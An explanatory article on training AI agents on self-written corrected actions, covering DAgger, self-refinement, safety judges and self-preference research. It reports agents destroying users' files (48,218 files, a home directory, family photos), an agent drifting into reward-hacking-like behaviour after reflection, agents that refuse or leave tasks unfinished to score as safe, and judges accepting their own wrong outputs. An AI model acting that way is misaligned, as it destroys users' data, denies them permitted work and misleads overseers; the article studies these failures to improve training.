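# Training AI agents on their own corrected actions

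## Agents, corrected actions and training data

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. The model receives a task and writes a command, such as one to run a program or edit a file. Software executes the command and returns the result, then the model writes its next command, and this repeats until the task ends. Agents now work in code repositories, web browsers and people's home folders, and some of the actions they propose are unsafe. Developers can respond by obtaining a safer action for the same situation and training the model on it. In many versions of this method, the safer action comes from the same model that proposed the unsafe one, which makes the training data cheap to produce but raises doubts about its quality.

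The field borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. A *situation* is the task together with everything the agent has done and seen so far. An *action* is what the agent does next, often a piece of written reasoning followed by a tool command. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations, actions and results in one attempt at a task. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the situation at turn $t$ as

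$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task, each $a$ an action and each $o$ the result that came back. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable weights. Since an agent's earlier actions are part of its input, a mistake at turn 3 is still there at turn 30.

### Why one action can matter more than one sentence

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models a chat reply as a one-step problem, in which the episode ends once the model responds to the prompt. Agents act over many steps, and they can produce text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, or take tool actions, which fetch new information or change the world. A person usually reads a chat reply before an error in it can do damage, whereas an agent's wrong command runs without that check.

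An agent can destroy data very quickly. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's account of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of his project. The old copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but in this case pointed to his live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The agent then admitted the mistake, but this did not restore the files. Developers train models specifically to avoid this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety document for a coding model, lists "Avoid data-destructive actions" among the mitigations in the model's training.

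### Three corrections of one action

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent finds a large folder called `old_data` and proposes to delete it without looking inside. *Automating Safety Enhancement for LLM-based Agents with Synthetic Risk Scenarios* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the request "Please help me clean up the system" leads an agent to a command that erases everything on the machine. A *corrected action* is one that someone proposes instead of the deletion in the same situation. There are at least three candidates.

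The agent could refuse, in which case nothing gets deleted but the disk stays full. If a developer measures only safety, refusal looks better than it is. Zhou and colleagues score agents by the share of risky scenarios in which an evaluator labels none of several attempts unsafe. An agent that declined every request could presumably score very well on this measure while being useless.

The agent could ask the user whether `old_data` matters. OpenAI (2025) recommends something like this in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the Spec, a model should reason about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects, so an agent that asks at every step falls short too. Permission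 for one action also doesn't prevent damage from another. According to The Indian Express' *'I nearly had a heart attack'*, the investor Nick Davidov let an Anthropic desktop agent delete what it had identified as temporary Office files. By his account, the agent then tried to rename something and deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photos.

The agent could instead list the folder's contents and check how large the files are, when they last changed, and whether any are links to other locations. Listing changes nothing on the disk and moves the task forward, so in this example it is probably the best of the three options. But the agent still has to decide whether to delete anything, and if it fails to recognise a junction in the listing, it will make the same mistake with more confidence. A judge who sees only the listing command will rightly approve it, but won't learn whether the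 trajectory ends well.

### How a correction becomes training data

*Supervised fine-tuning* means training a model to make given example outputs more probable. The developer takes a situation $s$ and a corrected action $\tilde a$, which consists of $m$ tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_j \mid s, \tilde a_{<j}).$$

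Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the next token of the corrected action, given the tokens before it. The sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole action. If the policy gives the listing command a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. The formula does not include the deletion that the agent first proposed. The deletion's probability falls only because all probabilities must sum to one, and the listing command may gain most of its share from a third action instead. Developers who want to lower the deletion's probability directly use a *preference pair*, which consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as better. Training then shifts probability from the worse output to the better one.

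To get the policy to correct its own action, developers usually add something to its input, such as a critique, an instruction or an error message. The deployed agent will not see this addition, called the *cue*, so training needs *cue removal*, in which the model learns to give the corrected action from the original input alone. If $c$ is the cue, the developer samples $\tilde a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, c)$ and then computes the loss above with $s$ only. Keeping $c$ in the loss would instead teach the agent to behave well after a cue. Anthropic's Constitutional AI used the same pattern with a chat model, which revised its own replies.

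In AutoSafe, a system from Zhou and colleagues, an evaluator model checks each action in a simulated environment. If it finds an action unsafe, a "reflector" model writes a comment on the danger, the agent revises the action, and the evaluator checks again, until it accepts an action or the attempts run out. The training example pairs the original situation with the accepted action and omits the reflector's comment. Zhou and colleagues call this self-reflection, but the evaluator and the reflector are both GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while the models being trained are smaller open ones. Methods labelled "self-correction" often rely on a second model in this way.

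*On-policy data* is data that the current version of the model produced. After each update, the earlier data is no longer on-policy, because the updated model is a different policy.

### Three authors

A person, a stronger model or the policy itself can write the corrected action. A person can often tell what the user would have wanted, which is the main difficulty in the disk example, but people are slow and expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add that expert demonstrations cover only a narrow range of scenarios and never show the agent what would have happened if it had made its own choices instead of the expert's.

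A stronger model costs much less than a person and can label every turn of thousands of trajectories. However, a company training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use. The student is also trained on the stronger model's mistakes as if they were correct answers.

The policy is always available to correct its own actions, and using it requires only compute. It writes corrections in its own format, with the tools and habits it already has. However, it may not be able to produce a better action than the one it took.

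### The expert in the learner's own situations

Older work on imitation learning assumed that the corrections came from an expert, and its main result concerns where the expert should give them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts with a learner that copies recordings of an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in expectation, because one mistake takes it into situations missing from the recordings, where it errs more. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the bound is 25 mistakes.

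Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, optionally with the expert taking some of the steps, and record every situation that comes up.
3. Have the expert name the action it would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

If the resulting policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately. With $u = 1$, the 25 mistakes in the earlier example fall to at most half a mistake.

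The value of $u$ stays small when an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. No expert can recover a deleted folder that has no copy, and in the worst case $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, which makes the bound no better than the one for plain imitation. Learning to recover from mistakes helps little with irreversible ones, so the agent has to be trained on a correction of the `old_data` deletion before a real deletion happens. That correction can come from a simulation or from a proposed command that nobody ran.

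DAgger performed as the theory predicts on tasks where recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, with a human expert giving the correct steering for each image. Adding more recordings of the human's good laps did not improve the controller, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The controller that imitated it kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never demonstrated what to do right next to one.

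Li and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They generated trajectories in which either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher was randomly chosen to act at each turn, with the teacher acting less and less often. The teacher labeled every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, their 8-billion-parameter student resolved 29.8% of the issues, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful trajectories. A 4-billion-parameter student resolved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

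### When the learner replaces the expert

All of this supports training in situations that the learner reaches, but not training on actions that the learner writes. The two are easy to confuse because both are called on-policy data. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating them in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They let a student model begin a software task and handed it over to a stronger model at a random turn. They kept only trajectories whose final code passed the unit tests, and excluded the student's own turns from the loss. Together with ordinary expert trajectories, this data raised a 32-billion-parameter student from 31.2% to 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Including the student's turns in the loss lowered the score to 31.8%, which removed nearly all of the gain, but it made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter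 student. Training on trajectories that the student had completed alone helped the smaller student little or not at all and severely harmed the larger one, although all of those trajectories had passed the tests.

Part of the problem was that an agent can succeed despite taking bad steps. Some passing trajectories contained long loops in which the agent repeatedly read the same file. These trajectories made up only 3.6% of the data in the 32-billion-parameter setting, but leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. The experiment shows that selecting trajectories by outcome alone can let through enough damaging steps to lower the score. It does not prove that self-written corrections fail, because the data contained raw actions, not corrections.

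The theory also changes when the learner takes the expert's place. DAgger's bound says that the learner ends up nearly as good as the expert who wrote the labels. If the labels come from the policy itself when given a cue, the same argument can at best show that the agent will behave about as well without the cue as it did with it. The theorem also assumes that the expert stays the same from round to round, whereas a policy that corrects itself changes with each update.

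Developers train agents on their own corrected actions for practical reasons. Self-written corrections need no annotators or stronger model, and their number is limited only by computing power. They are also close to what the model would naturally produce, so training can focus on the decision rather than on someone else's style. This last argument is plausible, but Lauffer and colleagues found that at the larger size, the useful turns were the ones the student had not written.

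The central difficulty is that the same agent makes the error and writes the correction. If the agent proposed to delete `old_data` because it assumes anything called "old" is unused, a request for a safer action may produce a plan to move the folder to the trash and then empty the trash. This plan sounds more careful but rests on the same assumption. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar case. The agent ran a test to check that a clean-up script could never target the developer's home directory. The test correctly recognised the directory as a dangerous target, but its own clean-up step reused the same variable and deleted the directory.

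There is a case for optimism as well. A model may know perfectly well that one should look inside a folder before deleting it and merely fail to apply the knowledge in the middle of a long task, in which case a cue is all it needs. How often that is so is an empirical matter, and the answer depends on who does what. The methods so far divide the work very differently:

| Method | Who finds the fault | Who writes the new action | Who accepts it | Which model is trained |
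|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Nobody; the expert labels every situation | A human player or a planning program | Nobody; the expert counts as right | Small game controllers |
| Li and colleagues | Nobody; the teacher labels every turn | A 30B teacher model | Nobody; the teacher counts as right | 4B and 8B students |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Nobody; the handover comes at a random turn | A stronger model | Unit tests and a filter for loops | 7B and 32B students |
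| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | The agent, after a reflection by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Open models of 7B to 70B |

Training on self-written corrections has four steps, and an error can survive each of them. In the *propose* step, the policy is given a cue and writes an action to replace the deletion of `old_data`. In the *judge* step, a model, a rule or a person (the *judge*) decides whether the replacement is good enough to train on. In the *train* step, the developer removes the cue and updates the weights, either by fine-tuning on the accepted action alone or by training on it paired with the deletion. In the *repeat* step, the developer runs the process again with the updated policy, which reaches new situations and makes new mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts an action in one round, the model that writes the next round's corrections will have been trained on it.

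## Does an agent act better after criticising its own action?

The propose step assumes that when a model criticises its own action and writes a new one, the new action is better on average. Researchers can test this without training anything. Suppose the agent has proposed deleting `old_data`. A developer can ask it to check the command for risks and try again, which gives it no new facts, or run the command on a copy of the disk and tell the agent that live files disappeared. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls a correction that relies on the model alone *intrinsic self-correction*. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from papers that report gains from outside information as if the model had found its own mistakes.

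### Critique without new information

The best-known method of this kind comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model writes a draft $y_0$ for the input $x$, comments on the draft, and rewrites it with all earlier drafts and comments in view:

$$f_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t).$$

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop for at most four rounds on seven tasks, none of which involved an agent with tools. For GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback step was the weak point in mathematics, where ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source pointed out which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than 5%, so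 the models could evidently repair some errors that they could not find.

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in the same year, is closer to agent work. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, keeps the note in memory and tries the task again. The paper reported large gains in coding and decision-making, but the model did not have to discover its own failures. According to *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the feedback came from game environments, a code interpreter and, in question answering, the correct answers.

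Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with and without access to the correct answers. When the correct answers were used to stop the procedure as soon as the model was right, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% after two rounds and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to wrong options that look relevant, combined with a review request that makes the model more likely to change its answer.

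A little algebra shows why stopping at the right moment matters so much. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right, $c$ the probability that revision repairs a wrong answer, and $b$ the probability that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after revision is

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c - p\,b,$$

which exceeds $p$ only if $c/b > p/(1-p)$. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, revision has to repair wrong answers about 21 times as readily as it spoils right ones. A reliable outside signal sets $b$ to zero, because the system leaves right answers alone, and then any repair at all is a gain. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows its answer is wrong will gain even by guessing among the remaining options. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) reaches a compatible view of earlier experiments: *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) describes reflection as most effective when initial accuracy is low,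 the questions are hard and external verification is available.

Some of the gains in *Self-Refine* also depended on a weak initial prompt. On a task that asks for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the initial prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and refinement lowered it to 75.1%. Such comparisons are also uneven because refinement uses several model calls and the baseline uses only one. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses, whereas a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

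Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024, checking whether each experiment began with the best first response that the available information allowed. They found no convincing evidence that models improve their responses in general tasks when prompted to give themselves feedback, except in tasks that split into separately checkable parts. Reliable external feedback and fine-tuning on large amounts of data did work. The negative results they list include code generation and plan generation, both common tasks for agents.

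Newer work has not overturned these findings. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares model revision with human revision and finds that a model asked to revise without new information behaves much as if it were generating a fresh answer. The weakest step in revision varied by task and model, so better error detection would not fix every case. A developer collecting corrections could easily test whether critique helps by sampling a second action without it and comparing that with the action revised after critique.

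### Agents that check an action before running it

Evidence from mathematics applies only partly to agent safety, because a maths problem has one correct answer while several actions can be safe, and because a model that starts with a low safety score has little room to get worse when it revises. Zhou and colleagues tested self-checking directly on agents, as a baseline for their training method. The agent judged its proposed action before executing it, and reflected and revised if it did not consider the action safe. They also tested a simpler alternative, adding a safety instruction to the agent's prompt. This tests whether a better first request would work as well, a question raised by Huang and colleagues.

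Each of the two test sets contains 50 risky scenarios. One derives from ToolEmu, an existing benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, and the other, SEDA, comes from Zhou and colleagues' own generator. The figures are the percentage of scenarios handled safely in a single try:

| Model | ToolEmu: plain | ToolEmu: safety instruction | ToolEmu: self-check | SEDA: plain | SEDA: safety instruction | SEDA: self-check |
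|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 13.0 | 30.6 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 38.8 | 26.0 | 17.9 | 36.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.0 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 42.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 28.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 16.3 | 22.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
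| GLM-4 9B | 36.0 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

Self-checking more than doubled the scores of both Llama models on both sets. It lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini on both sets, and a one-off safety instruction worked much better for those two models. With 50 scenarios, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so GPT-4o's loss of roughly four scenarios on ToolEmu could be due to chance. The Llama gains of 12 scenarios or more probably aren't due to chance. These models are all old, and the results don't closely follow model ability, since Claude gained too.

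A GPT-4o evaluator assigned the safety scores, and its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The human annotators reached 0.63 with each other. Zhou and colleagues measured task completion for the plain and trained models but not for the self-checking ones, so some of the Llama gain may come from agents that did less.

In the GPT-4o row, GPT-4o checked its own actions as an agent, and then as an evaluator it marked 74% of the ToolEmu scenarios unsafe. Either the agent's check passed actions that the same model rejected as an evaluator, or its revisions failed to fix them. The two roles used different prompts, so this result alone does not show a bias towards the agent's own actions.

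Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both task completion and safety in *SafeBranch*. Their agents, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, carry out simulated household tasks from the IS-Bench benchmark, where hazards arise from the agent's own behaviour, such as leaving a stove on after cooking. A task counts as a safe success only if the agent completes it without breaking a safety constraint. As baselines for a training method, the researchers tested two kinds of self-monitoring that involved no training.

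In *self-verification*, the model checks each action against a list of risk types before execution. If it flags the action, it is shown its verdict and proposes a new action, up to a fixed number of retries. The last proposal runs even if the model flags it. On 32 evaluation tasks, safe success rose from 0.031 to 0.071, or about one additional task, while overall task success fell from 0.656 to 0.607. Task success fell more on the larger variants of the benchmark. With an extra object placed in each of 147 scenes, it fell from 0.899 to 0.693, and safe success stayed at about 0.05. With the target object replaced in 138 tasks, task success fell from 0.803 to 0.651, and safe success rose from 0.048 to 0.082.

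The method did somewhat better on SafetyALFRED, a different household benchmark, where the share of hazards handled correctly rose from 0.274 to 0.323. Most of the improvement was on property damage hazards (0.034 to 0.159), while accuracy on food spoilage fell slightly. A model with a checklist can apparently catch some kinds of hazard in its own plans but still miss others.

The other baseline, *lookahead*, gave the agent more information and did worse. The model proposed two actions, the simulator executed each one and then reset, and the model rated the safety of the two resulting scenes. The agent took the higher-rated action. Safe success on the 32 tasks fell to zero and task success to 0.219. The model rated only safety, so an action that left the task undone could easily get the higher rating, which may explain the low scores. The model saw the consequences of each action but still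 had to judge them itself, so a new observation is a weaker form of outside information than a verdict on whether the action was safe.

The same gap between changed behaviour and better results appears in work outside safety. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) describes an agent that reflects on the output of its tools and retries when the quality seems poor. Reflection by a language model substantially changed how the agent worked but, for a fixed number of retries, improved its output only modestly.

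### Reflection with a danger signal

The most informative experiment for unsafe actions comes from Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, who used the more recent models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and varied the signal while keeping the reflection procedure the same. The agent sees a *visible reward* for its actions. A *hidden* score records what the designer actually wanted, including safety, and the agent never sees it. The procedure repeats three times:

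1. The model writes complete action plans for several attempts, guided by a short list of behavioural rules.
2. The environment executes the plans and returns the visible reward. In one condition, it also returns a warning at each step where the action was dangerous, with no explanation.
3. The model reviews the attempts, forms hypotheses about what caused the warnings, and rewrites its rules.

The weights never change and each call starts afresh, so the rules hold everything the agent has learned. Gallego compared this method with reflection on the visible reward alone and with a fixed prompt without reflection. Five of the test environments are small grid puzzles, and five are text scenarios that pose the same problems as office and programming work.

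The database scenario resembles the disk example. The agent has to migrate a database and can either alter its structure step by step or replace it in a single action, which the instructions describe as simply faster. Replacement earns 2 extra points of visible reward and costs 10 hidden points for irreversible data loss. The other scenarios offer similar shortcuts: skimming documents in a compliance review, closing support tickets to improve a metric, or using a coding plugin that corrupts later work. Median hidden scores in the last round were as follows, with Claude before the slash and Gemini after it:

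| Scenario | Fixed prompt | Reflection on reward alone | Reflection with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration | 37 / 37 | 38 / 37 | 46 / 46 |
| Compliance review | 15 / 15 | 39 / 39 | 39 / 39 |
| Ticket handling | −10 / −10 | −1 / −10 | 10 / 10 |
| Coding plugin | −8 / −8 | 43 / 43 | 43 / 43 |

In the fifth scenario, a software deployment, the hidden score always equals the visible one, so only the warnings reflect safety. Agents with a fixed prompt bypassed the mandatory code review every time, while agents that received warnings stopped bypassing it.

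Reflection on reward alone solved the compliance and plugin scenarios because the shortcuts there also lowered the visible reward. In the compliance scenario, an auditor was present half the time and penalised skimming. The plugin usually made the task fail. In database migration, the agent saw no penalty for replacing the structure, and reflection did not change its behaviour. Claude's visible reward there was higher without warnings, when it destroyed data, than with them (49 versus 46).

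Gallego draws a stronger conclusion, that reflection on reward actively degrades safety. The main evidence comes from a grid puzzle called Boat Race, in which the agent should travel clockwise around a track. Claude did so at the start, with a hidden score of 20. In the run that Gallego reports in detail, the agent reversed direction after two rounds of reflection on reward, and its hidden score fell to −10. Self-criticism did ruin a good policy here, but the term reward hacking, which means pursuing visible reward at the expense of the real goal, fits poorly because the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. The agent seems to have reasoned its way into a plan that was worse by both measures. The outcome also varied, since at least one of Claude's three runs ended with the safe policy intact, and in most of the other environments reflection on reward did no worse than a fixed prompt.

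The comparison has another weakness. Agents in the reward-only condition read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including dangerous ones, and were asked in the reflection prompt to work out which attempts had triggered warnings. The experiment therefore compares accurate warnings with false reassurance. In no condition did agents criticise their own safety without being told whether there had been danger, so the experiment can't show what unaided safety criticism would have achieved. It does show that these models readily accept a false all-clear, which is a practical concern for any agent whose monitor misses dangerous actions.

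Accurate warnings worked even when they contained very little information. Most environments needed only one or two rounds, and in the three grid puzzles for which Gallego reports the comparison, a single warning per attempt, without the step number, eventually led to equally safe behaviour. The models worked out the explanation themselves. For example, in a puzzle where pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, Claude concluded that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. The warnings helped only when the agent also understood its surroundings. Agents given minimal descriptions of the environment could not think of an alternative route.

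Gallego also tested false alarms by attaching spurious warnings to harmless steps. When half of all harmless steps triggered one, Claude's average hidden score across the grid puzzles fell by 15%, and its score in one puzzle fell by 59%. Gallego did not test missed dangers, but expects them to do more harm. Apart from the deliberate false alarms, the warnings were always right because they came directly from the hidden score. Real monitors will be less accurate, and the test environments are small, with a handful of actions to choose from. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) adds that the research on *Self-Refine* and Reflexion covers single tasks or short series of attempts, whereas agents now work through tasks too long for a model to read at once. Agents that grade their own progress over these longer tasks have more chances to misjudge it.

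### Revisions as training data

An agent that revises its actions at run time acts on every revision, including those that make a good action worse. A developer collecting training data can discard the bad revisions, so the method can work even if the average revision is poor, provided that some are good and the judge can recognise them. The judge's reliability therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the critique. Suppose that 40% of revisions are safe and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 20% of the unsafe ones, three quarters of the accepted data is safe. If it accepts 60% of the unsafe ones, the safe share falls to half.

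Before the judge sees anything, an outside signal can restrict revision to actions that really were unsafe, which sets $b$ to zero in the algebra above. The signal could be a failed test, an error message or a simulator's report of missing files. Asking the model to reconsider every action instead produces some pairs in which the "correction" is worse than the original, and a model trained on those pairs would learn to prefer the worse action.

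Outside signals also create a problem when the developer removes them before training. If a simulator reports that `old_data` contains live files, the agent will sensibly leave that folder alone. But without the report, nothing in the situation explains that choice, and a model trained on it may learn never to delete old folders. Listing the contents first is a better training target because the original situation already justifies it. The most useful signals therefore make the model reconsider what it already knows or look for the missing fact itself.

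A judge that checks only for hazards has the same weakness as the safety-only scores in the disk example. In the household tasks, self-verification lowered task success by up to 21 points and raised safe success only slightly, so training on such revisions could teach the agent to leave tasks unfinished. When there is no simulator or test to check whether an action is both safe and useful, the model that proposed the action is often also its judge.

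## How a model misjudges its own actions

The judge of a corrected action can be a person, a unit test or a separate scoring model, as in Anthropic's preference-model filter. The cheapest judge is the policy itself under a different prompt, but whatever led the model to propose a bad correction may then lead it to accept one too. The damage depends on two numbers: the probability $a$ that the judge accepts a safe action, and the probability $b$ that it accepts an unsafe one. (This $b$ is unrelated to the $b$ in the revision formula.)

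### The selection rule

Suppose a share $q$ of the proposed corrections is safe. The judge lets through a share $qa$ of all proposals as safe data and a share $(1-q)b$ as unsafe data. The odds of safe to unsafe in the accepted data are therefore

$$\frac{qa}{(1-q)\,b} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Judging multiplies the odds by $a/b$. If 60% of the proposals are safe, the odds start at 1.5 to 1, and three different judges would have these effects:

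| $a$ | $b$ | $a/b$ | Odds after judging | Safe share of accepted data | Share of proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.5 | 82% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 50% | 72% |

The second judge only discards data, while the third makes the data worse than using no judge. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal this, because the third judge accepts more than the first. In the disk example, a judge would behave like the third if it merely assumed that `old_data` is unused. It would then judge listing the folder's contents to be a pointless delay and deleting the folder to be progress.

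A *blind spot* is a class of situations in which the judge accepts unsafe actions at least as often as safe ones, so that $b \geq a$. A judge can have a blind spot even when its averages are good. For example, a judge might have $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ in nine tenths of all situations, and $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$ in the remaining tenth, perhaps those where a folder contains links. Its averages are then 0.87 and 0.27, and 83% of the data it accepts is safe. But a third of the unsafe data it accepts comes from that one tenth of situations, where half of the actions the policy learns are unsafe. The rule applies again in every later round.

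*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantities for models that check answers to problems. It defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For the first judge in the table, this would be 22 percentage points. To test whether the gain predicts the improvement from retrying, Lu and colleagues had 12 models solve problems and the same 12 models check the answers, in all 144 combinations. Each solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer, up to a limit of ten attempts. The gain calculated from a single round of checking predicted the actual improvement well, and the prediction was better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

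### When the judge shares the proposer's errors

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by unrelated models. Among the models trained to follow instructions, better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. When one model checked another, it accepted more wrong answers the more similar the two models' solutions were.

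Part of the reason may be harmless, since newer models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. But such checking would not explain why similarity between two different models matters.

The type of task also mattered. Checking a filled-in Sudoku is much easier than solving one, whereas checking a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. Agent safety probably involves both kinds of task. The command alone shows that a script deletes files, but a judge would need the information the agent lacked to determine whether anyone still needs those files.

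Much of the other evidence concerns *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output when choosing among several. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, so a high rate of self-preference is weak evidence of bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with checkable answers to separate deserved from undeserved preference. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told who had written which. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the strongest judges chose their own, they were usually right. On a set of maths problems called MATH500, the best models were right in more than 95% of such cases.

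The results were very different when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other one was right. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the eleven models, still preferred its own answer in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and in 73% on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. The faulty reasoning that led a model to a wrong answer may well lead it to prefer that answer when it judges.

Developers need corrected actions only where the policy doesn't already act well, so the training data comes mostly from situations the policy got wrong. A judge that shares the policy's errors can be excellent on average and still be weak in those situations.

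Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dispute the usual explanation for such results. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose almost at random, or accept wrong answers in general, and so sometimes vote for its own. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much more often the judge had voted for its own. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had given its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote, but only 6.5 points of this remained after the comparison. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In a few cases much of the bias remained, including 22.9 of 43.5 points for one Gemma 2 model.

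This convincingly corrects the claim that models favour themselves, but people who train on the accepted data still have a problem. The judge still accepts wrong answers, and $b$ is just as high whether the cause is favouritism or ignorance. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote an answer can help only against favouritism, while fixing ignorance requires a more knowledgeable judge.

### Rating one's own revisions

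*Pride and Prejudice*, an earlier study by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), tracked how six models rated their own work across up to ten rounds of self-criticism and revision. The models translated sentences, wrote text containing given concepts and solved maths problems, but none of the tasks involved an agent. A revision replaced the earlier version only if the model itself scored it higher.

Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score $\hat\theta_i$ for each output and its true score $\theta_i$:

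$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right).$$

They also measured how lopsided the differences were, because a few large overestimates and many small underestimates can average to zero. Translation scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect sentence. Most of the true scores came from automatically comparing the output with a reference translation, but one graduate student rated a sample of Yoruba-to-English translations by hand. Measured against the student's ratings, self-bias rose from 8.06 in the first draft to 14.6 in the tenth revision for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations became more fluent but not measurably more accurate.

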